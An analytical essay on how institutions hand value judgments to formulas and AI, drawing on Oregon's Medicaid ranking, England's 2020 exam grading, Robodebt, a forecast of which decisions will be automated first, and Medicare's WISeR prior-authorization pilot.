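If managers start rewarding adjusters for settling within the range, the range becomes a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. A benefits office might notice that its best caseworkers have few decisions overturned on appeal and start paying bonuses for having few overturned. Caseworkers could then earn the bonus by making appeals harder to file, and a low number would no longer indicate good decisions.

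Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1976, holds that the more an indicator matters to social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to test scores taught pupils the answers to the test. The scores became useless as a measure, and the children missed the lessons they would otherwise have had.

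In both cases, the people pursuing the number may know that it isn't the real goal, but people can also forget this. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people with rich and subtle values enter institutions that offer simple, usually numerical versions of those values, and then adopt the simple versions as their own. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps, even when a sore knee needs rest. Removing a bonus can stop people from gaming a number, but it won't help someone who now wants the number for its own sake.

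Nguyen relies on examples and argument rather than measurement, and some people who adopt a simple goal are glad they did. Still, the Dutch agencies fit the account reasonably well. By the mid-1990s the student grants agency was so focused on processing forms that service to students had suffered, according to its own managers. The agency that collected traffic fines initially left its telephone number off penalty notices because it thought the public shouldn't be able to reach it. Offices like these are unlikely to notice on their own that a formula has gone wrong, so outsiders or people whose job is to examine the results will probably have to start any reversal.

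### Oregon reorders its list by hand

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor Americans. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died after the state had refused to cover a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who led the state senate, wanted to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A 1989 law set up a commission of 11 people to rank treatments by importance. The legislature would then decide how far down the list to fund.

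The commission's first method was a formula:

priority ratio = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Treatments with lower ratios ranked higher. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a congressional study, explains where the quality-of-life figures came from. Interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate conditions such as using a wheelchair or having an upset stomach on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health).

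The ranking appeared in May 1990 and put tooth caps just above surgery for appendicitis. Figures published by the physician David Hadorn in 1991 explain why. A cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four years, or about $119 per quality-adjusted year. An appendectomy cost $5,744 and improved it by 0.97 for 48 years, or about $123 per quality-adjusted year. The state could cap 150 teeth for the price of one appendectomy, and under the formula those 150 small benefits together were worth slightly more than one person's life.

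DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the state, recount in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that all the commissioners rejected the list the formula produced. The commission's chair called it "disastrous" in CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements plan using prioritized list of medical services*, which notes that diaper rash came out as a top concern. The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, starting with treatments that save a life and lead to full recovery. It then moved individual treatments "by hand" until the order matched its members' judgment. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) cites the episode as evidence of the "rule of rescue", the strong urge to save someone in immediate danger even when the money would do more good elsewhere.

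However, the formula may not have been tested fairly, because most of the data on cost-effectiveness didn't exist, as the chair admitted. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The formula's ranking had almost no correlation with those estimates (−0.08), while the 1991 list had a correlation of 0.39. The commissioners' judgment therefore matched the estimates better than the formula designed to measure cost-effectiveness. Better data would have removed some of the absurd results, but it wouldn't have settled whether treating 150 teeth can be worth more than saving a life.

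The state never used the 1990 ranking, so nobody lost treatment because of it. The revised list had opponents too, including liberal Democrats in Congress and the American Academy of Pediatrics. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve it, saying that the public's ratings undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. The commission removed the survey results and produced another version, in which 85% of the items kept almost the same rank. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, reports that this version took effect in 1994 and soon attracted few complaints. By then the state had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid.

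Discretion had also returned in less formal ways. Some doctors chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness fell below it, a well-meant example of Goodhart's law. Managed-care plans, which covered 87% of patients, could pay for treatments below the line from their own budgets. One plan approved a $75,000 treatment for a nine-year-old with a brain tumor. The list lasted three decades, but the Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that after January 1, 2027, federal officials would no longer let the state deny care because of a treatment's rank.

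### England's exam grades

The British government canceled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual asked teachers what grade each pupil would have received and how the pupils in each subject ranked against each other. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so it built a model to keep results in line with earlier years. At the center of the method in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) is a calculation of the share of a school's pupils who should get each grade in a subject:

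*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of pupils at the school who got that grade in recent years. The model uses each group's previous exam results to predict the share who would get the grade, *q* for this year's pupils and *p* for the earlier ones, and *r* is the fraction of this year's pupils who have previous results. Suppose 20% of a school's history pupils used to get an A, *q* is 26%, *p* is 21% and *r* is 0.8. The school may award an A to 24% of its pupils, or 6 in a class of 25. If no pupils qualify for a higher grade, the top six in the teacher's ranking get an A and the seventh gets a B, even if the teacher had predicted an A for that pupil.

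The formula made no allowance for a pupil who was much better than the school's record. It also treated schools differently, because very small classes, which were more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that the overall adjustments were similar for richer and poorer pupils. Richer pupils lost slightly more at the top grades, and poorer pupils lost slightly more at lower grades.

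Results for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, came out on August 13. The model had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' assessments, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*, or about 280,000 grades. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, head teachers and members of the governing party complained, and lawyers prepared challenges. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for a formal review on August 14. Scotland had already abandoned its own adjustments. On August 17, Ofqual announced that pupils would get the teacher's grade unless the calculated one was higher. Its chair apologized, and Ofqual conceded in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the approach "did not command public confidence".

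Ofqual's aim of protecting the meaning of a grade was reasonable. With the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. But Ofqual could only have prevented that rise by lowering particular pupils' grades without any evidence of how those pupils would have done.

### Robodebt

Australia pays welfare benefits every two weeks and reduces them when a recipient earns more. The government had long compared the incomes people reported with their annual tax records. Staff investigated the mismatches, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* explains. From 2015 an automated program, soon known as Robodebt, treated a mismatch as an overpayment unless the recipient proved otherwise. If someone didn't respond, the case went to a debt collector.

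The calculation divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other half she has no work and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight. Her income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the program calculates that she should have received only A$100 in each fortnight she was out of work. It therefore bills her for 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, though she owes nothing.

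Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits often have irregular earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the later inquiry, adds that students are especially likely to be affected because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Some of the debts went back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so recipients had to find payslips that were many years old. The government saved money on investigators by passing their work to recipients, who were much worse placed to do it.

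The program's measure of success also counted its mistakes as achievements. By 2019 it had reportedly identified more than 734,000 overpayments worth A$2 billion. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. (The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a press statement, puts the number of victims above 500,000.)

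Recipients, public servants, community groups and lawyers all objected, and by the end of 2016 the criticism was heavy and public. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals also rejected income averaging many times. But these were unpublished first-level rulings that each settled only one person's debt, so the government could accept each loss and keep using the method.

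That changed when a legal aid office took test cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government withdrew the first applicant's debt, but in November it conceded in a second case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaged income alone that month, about three years after the public criticism began. In 2020 it settled a class action and canceled the averaged debts. Catherine Holmes, commissioner of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called the program "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*). Her public inquiry made 57 recommendations.

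### What predicts a reversal

| | Oregon | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before the reversal | None, as the list was never in force | About 280,000 lowered A-level grades | About 433,000 people with false debts |
| Time to reversal | Months | Four days | More than four years |
| What people could compare | The whole ranking | Calculated grades with teachers' grades | Only their own debt with their own records |
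| Who forced the change | The commission itself | Pupils, parents, schools and politicians | Lawyers, through the Federal Court |

Australian newspapers reported on people with false debts for years before Robodebt ended, so visible victims were not enough to stop the program quickly. Its letters reached people one at a time and made many of them think they had done something wrong, whereas in England hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning.

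An explicit ranking seems to have helped more. Anyone could see that tooth caps ranked above appendicitis and know something was wrong without understanding the formula. English pupils could compare the calculated grade with their teacher's. People who received a Robodebt letter had no similar comparison, and needed old payslips and knowledge of the benefit rules to check the sum.

People hurt by the English formula organized against it and sped up its reversal, as advocates for older Americans had done when they objected to EPA's lower value for elderly lives. But poor Oregonians had little influence over the first ranking. Bodenheimer reports that only 5% of those at the commission's public meetings were on Medicaid. Poor Oregonians were protected by 11 commissioners who read the list before anyone used it and had the authority to change it.

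Courts mattered most where the other pressures had failed. Lawsuits are slow, and they require a lawyer and an applicant whose case the government can't quietly settle, but they can still work against an agency that ignores press coverage. American scholars whose humanities grants the government canceled also sued, which led to a ruling in 2026.

How hard it was to withdraw the formula probably mattered too. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file, and Oregon had a commission ready to reorder its list. The Australian government would have had to hire investigators again and give up money it had already counted as savings.

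Three cases suggest a pattern but do not prove one, especially since all three formulas were eventually withdrawn. The comparison should also include Colossus, a formula that survived. Each claimant sees one offer and settles in private, with no list showing whether someone with the same injury received twice as much.

A quick reversal does not show that the formula was the worse choice, either. The higher grades of 2020 also disadvantaged some people, including those who had taken the same exams a year earlier and would compete with the 2020 pupils for jobs, but they had no letter or lowered grade to protest about.

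## Which value judgments the record says will be automated first

Lenders, parole boards, dam builders and welfare agencies adopted formulas at very different speeds. Those differences suggest which value judgments organizations will hand to machines first, though this is an inference from only a few cases.

The forecast needs a standard for when a judgment has been delegated to a machine. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* reviews 21 studies of automated decisions in government using a four-level scale. A system can prepare information for an official, suggest a decision, decide unless an official intervenes, or decide with no official involved. This forecast counts a judgment as delegated once the machine's answer stands in most cases, either because officials rarely intervene or because they approve nearly everything it suggests.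 By that standard, Illinois never delegated parole decisions, because its board treated the score as advice.

### Six features that favor early delegation

Judgments made in high volume are more likely to be delegated, because the savings per case have to add up to cover the system's fixed cost, as in the delegation inequality. That cost is lower when a rule, number or recorded outcome already exists. Lenders, for example, already had ledgers showing who had repaid, and the Dutch student grants agency had defined its standard decisions before it let a computer make them.

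An organization that bears little of the harm from mistakes has more reason to delegate a judgment to a machine, but only while the machine makes more mistakes than the staff. This effect should weaken as machines improve.

Organizations also delegate sooner when the people they judge cannot easily contest the result. This factor overlaps with the share of harm the organization bears, because appeals are one of the main ways that harm reaches it.

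Some organizations, like the Army Corps of Engineers, also need a procedure they can defend against critics.

The last feature is that people can reword the judgment as a question of fact. "Has this man earned his release?" becomes "Will this man violate parole?", and "Who needs a nurse?" becomes "Who will cost the most next year?" An organization can then delegate the factual question to a machine without appearing to delegate the moral one.

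### The predicted order

The table scores ten judgments on each feature, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. All the scores are inferences.

| Judgment | High volume | Rule or record | Harm falls on others | Hard to contest | Needs defending | Factual wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalties | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Content removal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
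| Job screening | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Medical necessity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Grant eligibility | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Hardship waivers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Organ allocation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Parole | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Sentencing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Setting the rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Small penalties come first because a camera can record the offense, a schedule sets the fine, and many people would rather pay than spend a day contesting it. The Netherlands automated its speeding fines in 1990, so ranking small penalties first is more a check against history than a prediction.

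Judgments about content moderation, job applicant screening and medical necessity tie for second place. A platform loses very little when it wrongly removes a post, but whether a joke is harassment is hard to word as a question of fact. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done, and they seldom learn why they were rejected. Medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs a treatment enough for an insurer to pay for it, sounds like a medical fact and has written guidelines, but patients can appeal, and their doctors may help them.

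Grant programs have written criteria and must explain how they spend other people's money, but they usually handle fewer cases. Hardship waivers, in which an office forgives a fee or a debt, involve applicants with little power to object. Disagreement over how to measure hardship has held back their automation.

Organ allocation has the opposite profile, with few cases but good medical records and a strong need to show that nobody bought a place on the list. Transplant networks have ranked patients with formulas for decades, so the table puts this judgment too late in the order. The need for a defensible procedure may deserve more weight than it gets here.

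Parole boards have good records of violations, but few people make the decisions, prisoners usually get a hearing, and the board takes the blame when someone it released commits a crime. Sentencing happens in open court, with lawyers and a right of appeal, and no later event shows that a sentence was deserved. Setting the rules will be automated last because it is rare, organized groups fight over it, and there is seldom a past outcome to copy.

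Equal weights are as arbitrary here as in Burgess's parole table. Counting volume twice would change the order only by moving hardship waivers ahead of organ allocation. Hindsight is a bigger problem because it is easy to give high scores to judgments that machines already make.

Putri and Syahrina's review gives the forecast some independent support. Labor market governance, where decisions were already highly standardized, was more automated and left officials less discretion. Welfare, general administration and the courts kept more human involvement, and police officers kept the most discretion. This suggests that having an existing rule makes automation much more likely. But the review includes only one study of policing and one of courts, and 10 of its 21 studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands.

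A researcher could test the order by comparing the judgments in pairs. Ten judgments make 45 pairs, 41 of which have different totals. In a given country, the researcher would record which judgment in each pair was delegated first. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so a result near half would refute the table. It would also count against the table if machines settled most criminal sentences before they settled most grant applications.

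### Cut-offs that nobody decides to delegate

An organization can keep a contested decision and still delegate the definitions and cut-offs within it to a machine. This probably happens early, and often without anyone choosing it. When a question is openly moral, some people object and someone has to answer to them, but a missing definition goes undiscussed. A language model will usually supply one without pointing out that it was missing.

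In 2025, for example, an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organization ProPublica obtained the tool's instructions, which directed a language model to flag contracts that didn't directly support patient care, and to look for unreasonable prices and diversity programs. The instructions didn't define a reasonable price or a diversity program. They gave some detail on patient care, but left the model to work out which medical equipment was "critical".

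ProPublica reported that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including one for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had failed to extract any details of that contract, and its output listed the lack of evidence of clinical support as a reason to flag it. Somebody should have decided whether missing information counts for or against a contract, but apparently nobody did.

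The people running the tool adjusted its cut-off only toward flagging more contracts. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by an earlier error dealt with contracts the model had missed, not ones it had flagged wrongly. Department staff were supposed to vet the list, so the tool had not taken over the final decision, but its definitions determined which contracts they would look at.

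Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, measured what quantities language models choose when a rule requires only a "reasonable" one. They asked 26 models and about 250 people for the legally reasonable quantity in 25 situations, asking each model 20 times. The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of the people's answers, but the typical values for models and people were sometimes far apart.

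| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

Suppose an immigration agency tells a model to flag anyone the agency has held for an unreasonably long time. A man on his 30th day would be flagged under the people's median limit but not under the models' median limit. The agency might never learn that its model was using a limit of about 90 days.

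Patel and colleagues think the models may favor governments and corporations. The models may instead be repeating existing rules. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and when asked how much notice a landlord should give, nearly every model answered 24 hours, a common legal minimum. If so, the models' answers reflect more knowledge of the law than the survey respondents' answers did. But an agency that asks what is reasonable may want to know whether the customary period is too long.

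On most questions, the models also agreed with each other more than people did. Having copies of one model apply a vague rule, instead of a hundred officials, will replace many different cut-offs with nearly uniform ones. Detention was an exception. The models' answers varied far more than people's, so an agency that switched models might change its detention limit by weeks.

Developers settle some of these questions before any agency writes an instruction. Part of a model's training depends on people or other models choosing the better of two answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that the written principles for this choice often conflict. For example, an accurate answer to a medical question may frighten the patient, so whoever compares the answers must decide whether accuracy or reassurance matters more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues found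 that annotators in two widely used datasets of these comparisons had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

An audit of organizations that use language models would refute this forecast if it found that most of them had a record of a named person choosing each important definition and cut-off, or that they delegated openly moral choices to machines first and kept setting the cut-offs themselves. Organ allocation already counts against the forecast, because committees debate the weights in the formula, often in public. The forecast is therefore more plausible for decisions that few outsiders watch.

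### Four rival explanations

The six features combine several theories that predict different orders when taken separately.

The simplest view is that cost determines which judgments are automated first. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy identify greater scale, lower cost and better quality as the main ways that automation can improve officials' decisions, but count fairness, manageability and political feasibility as serious concerns. If cost alone set the order, it would depend on the number of cases and the saving on each. Fines and job screening would come early, and parole and organ allocation late. The view would be wrong if organizations often automated rare judgments while leaving common, equally expensive ones to staff. Organ allocation fits that pattern, but one exception is weak evidence.

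Porter (1995) attributes delegation mainly to outsiders' distrust. He told Florin in *The Greatest Number* that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to depart from their rules, while doctors kept that freedom until recently. If he is right, public bodies with powerful critics will delegate first, and respected professions and private firms later. He also warned that welfare officials who decide by their own sense of need may favor people close to them. The theory would be wrong if private employers with no outside critics regularly adopted formulas before public agencies that do similar hiring.

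In *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks attributes the order in which judgments are automated to how much power the people being judged have. She compares data systems to a web that gets denser "as you go down the socioeconomic scale". She argues that automated welfare systems continue the work of the poorhouse, which discouraged people from seeking help and sorted the "deserving" poor from the "undeserving". In one of the book's cases, an automated welfare system in Indiana cut off a woman's benefits as she lay dying, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. The theory predicts that benefit checks, hardship waivers and child welfare investigations will be automated first, and judgments about wealthy people last.

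The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argues in *Weapons of Math Destruction* that the privileged "are processed more by people, the masses by machines" (quoted in Time's *This Mathematician Says Big Data Is Causing a 'Silent Financial Crisis'*, 2016). In her example, an expensive law firm relies on recommendations and interviews far more than a fast-food chain does. O'Neil also says that these systems are cheap and built to process people in bulk. A fast-food chain hires far more people than a law firm, so the example fits the cost explanation equally well.

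A researcher could separate the effects of power and cost by comparing two groups with similar numbers of cases and similar savings from automation but different influence. A city might receive 5,000 applications a year for emergency rent money and 5,000 from landlords who want tax relief. If cities automated both at about the same time, power would not explain the order. The record is mixed. Credit scores and Dutch speeding fines affected people of every class, and England used its grading formula on pupils from rich and poor families. Power may have more effect on how long a bad formula stays in use, since England dropped its formula four days after the results came out, while Robodebt continued for years.

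The fourth explanation is how easily someone can measure or check the result. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation used to be limited to routine work and is now limited to work people can measure. They note that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. If they are right, speeding fines should be automated early, because a photograph shows the speed, and hardship waivers and sentencing should be automated late.

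In their model, however, a task is safe to delegate if the machine costs less than the worker and checking the result costs less than the organization is willing to pay. When only the first condition holds, the task falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone", and competition may push firms to delegate it anyway. The hardship appeals in the earlier example fall into this zone. Ease of checking should therefore set the order only for organizations that bear the losses from their own mistakes. Even this narrower prediction would be refuted if such lenders or insurers delegated their hardest-to-check decisions first.

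These four judgments would separate the explanations best:

| Judgment | Cost | Distrust | Power | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding fines | Early | Middle | Middle | Early |
| Screening for low-paid jobs | Early | Late | Early | Late |
| Hardship waivers | Middle | Middle | Early | Late |
| Organ allocation | Late | Early | Late | Late |

Lending fits the explanations based on cost and ease of checking, while dams and organ allocation better fit the one based on distrust. No single explanation covers all the cases, which is the main reason for using six features.

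### How language models change the order

The older cases all come from a time when a machine needed a precise rule or a large set of past decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how this has changed in content moderation. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labeled safe or unsafe, but it never receives the policy they were applying. The newer model receives the written policy along with each post, so a gaming forum could write a rule about discussions of cheating and use it the same day without labeling any examples.

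OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the newer model, which also needs more time and computing power. The company runs small classifiers first to decide which content its own version of the model should examine. Language models therefore make the most difference to judgments that are too rare, or change too often, for anyone to have collected thousands of examples.

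Models can also apply vague terms. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models with ordinary people across nearly 10,000 simulated judgments about what is reasonable. The models reproduced the pattern of people's views even where legal textbooks teach something else. In negligence cases, for example, they gave more weight to what people normally do than to economic efficiency. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that models seem able to use a principle like "good for humanity" to make safer and more helpful decisions, even though it is almost too vague to mean anything. Neither result shows that a model will choose the right cut-off, as the 90-day detention limit illustrates. But an office can now delegate hardship waivers to a model without first defining hardship.

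Three of the six features therefore matter less than they used to: high volume, an existing rule or record, and factual wording. If they stopped mattering altogether, which is an extreme assumption, hardship waivers would move from a tie for sixth place to a tie for first with job screening, each scoring 5 out of 6 on the remaining three features. Medical necessity would rank below both. The order would then depend on who bears the harm, who can object and who needs a defense, so power and distrust would explain more of it and cost would explain less.

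This suggests that small offices will start delegating rare and loosely defined judgments, which the older pattern would have left to people. The forecast would be wrong if, by 2030, offices with a few hundred cases a year still left such judgments to their staff while larger agencies delegated them, or if agencies of every size delegated only judgments that already had detailed rules or long records.

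Setting the rules may not remain the last judgment to be automated either. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with AI. Officials apparently expect AI to do 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), and the department's top lawyer suggested that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) adds that DOGE had proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The paper links these plans to an administration that wants to change many rules while cutting the staff who would write them.

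Rule-setting is rare compared with hardship appeals, but each rule takes experts months, so a machine that writes one in minutes could save a lot of money, which the table's volume score doesn't reflect. A machine's draft doesn't settle the rule, because officials can change it, the public can comment on it, and courts can strike down the final version. But the draft contains definitions, exemptions and numerical limits, and officials who are short of time may leave most of them alone. Comparing the first machine draft of each rule with the published version would show whether they do. If most of the limits came from the model and survived without recorded discussion, the forecast that rule-setting will be automated last would be wrong.

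## Testing the forecast on Medicare reviews, grant cancellations, risk checks and arbitration

In January 2026 the US government began paying technology companies to help decide whether some Medicare patients need the treatment their doctors want to give them. This roughly fits the forecast, which ranked medical necessity near the top. Three other delegations from 2025 and 2026 are harder to reconcile with it. Government staff asked ChatGPT about humanities grants, Meta automated its checks on new products, and an arbitration body began offering an AI arbitrator to companies with lawyers.

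### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. It has usually paid for treatment without making doctors ask first. Regional contractors process the claims and sometimes check the medical records, but staff manually review less than 1% of claims, according to a 2016 figure cited in GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

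The pilot changes this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) and runs until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned a technology company to each state. The companies review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) counts 13 services, while Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) counts 41 types, presumably because it divides them more finely.

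A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the claim held for review. The company should normally answer an advance request within three days. It compares the patient's records with Medicare's coverage criteria, which CMS says the pilot does not change. Someone still has to decide whether the records meet those criteria, for example whether the notes show enough pain to justify another injection.

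AI can do more on its own when approving a request than when refusing one. CMS explains in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. The regional contractor then pays or denies the claim according to the company's answer.

### How a refusal earns money

The companies earn nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment at

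payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area, excluding the patient's share. The discount *d* is the fraction of claims for the service that the state's regional contractor denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps CMS from paying for savings it was already getting. The quality multiplier *q* is 1 for a company with a good quality score, 0.95 for a middling one and 0.9 for the worst.

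Suppose *B* is $1,000 and *d* is 10%. A company with a good score earns $225 for each refusal, and one with the worst score earns $202.50. A company could therefore make up for the worst score by refusing about 11% more requests. This makes the multiplier a weak deterrent, though CMS also has stronger penalties, such as withholding payment or removing a company from the pilot.

The main safeguard in the formula is that a company loses its payment if its refusal doesn't last. CMS pays nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, and it takes the money back if someone later wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, at the company's expense. The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these rules as a reason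 for companies to get the answer right the first time.

Whether they are depends on how many people challenge a wrong refusal. Suppose that a challenge always succeeds and costs the company $100 in staff time. If a fraction *r* of wrong refusals leads to a challenge, the average wrong refusal earns the company

225(1 − *r*) − 100*r*

This is positive when *r* is below 225/325, or about 69%. If doctors challenged half of the wrong refusals, the company would still make an average of $62.50 per wrong refusal.

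Appealing is also difficult because nobody can formally appeal a refusal given before treatment. The doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment anyway, submit the claim and wait for the denial before either of them can appeal. If the patient gives up and lives with the pain instead, there is no denial to appeal, and the company keeps its $225.

In the delegation inequality, the share of harm borne ranged from 0 to 1. For a wrong refusal under WISeR, that share can be negative because the company profits from the mistake. A wrong approval costs the company the $225 it would have earned by refusing. The regional contractors have no such stake because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but they review claims after the doctor has treated the patient and been paid.

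One part of the design reduces the number of requests the companies can refuse. From July 2026, doctors who had submitted at least ten requests and got 90% of them approved could become exempt from review, and the companies earn nothing on an exempt doctor's requests. The exemption protects doctors with good paperwork, but it doesn't help the patients of a doctor who does only two such procedures a year.

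### Delays and refusals

The first months went badly, though much of the trouble had little to do with AI. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. The Office of Senator Cantwell said that almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for steroid injections because of the delays. One cause was that the company's software was designed for a single person to handle each request, so if a hospital employee called in sick, colleagues couldn't follow up on that person's requests.

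Tahir interviewed Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He drove home and returned about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving.

CMS knew about some of these problems early. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records in March, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 pages in October. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March:

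- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, still had no working website for requests after CMS had extended the deadline by a month.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules.

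Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, also called the rollout "aggressive", according to Local News Matters.

Only the letter to Virtix questions the refusals themselves. EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that two companies together refused over 20,000. A company paid for each refusal might well do this, but so might an honest reviewer whose doctors have never had to fill in the forms before, especially since the companies can also refuse requests for technical errors. CMS officials took the second view and expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what to send, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The share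 of each company's refusals that doctors got overturned would help to separate the two explanations, as would an audit of unchallenged refusals.

CMS justifies the pilot by arguing that much of this care does not help patients. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit, according to Medical Economics. Unnecessary procedures can also cause bleeding and infection, so refusing them can protect a patient as well as save money. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center responsible for the pilot, said the pilot was not meant to deny care.

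The Brown researchers and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states got 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the team couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

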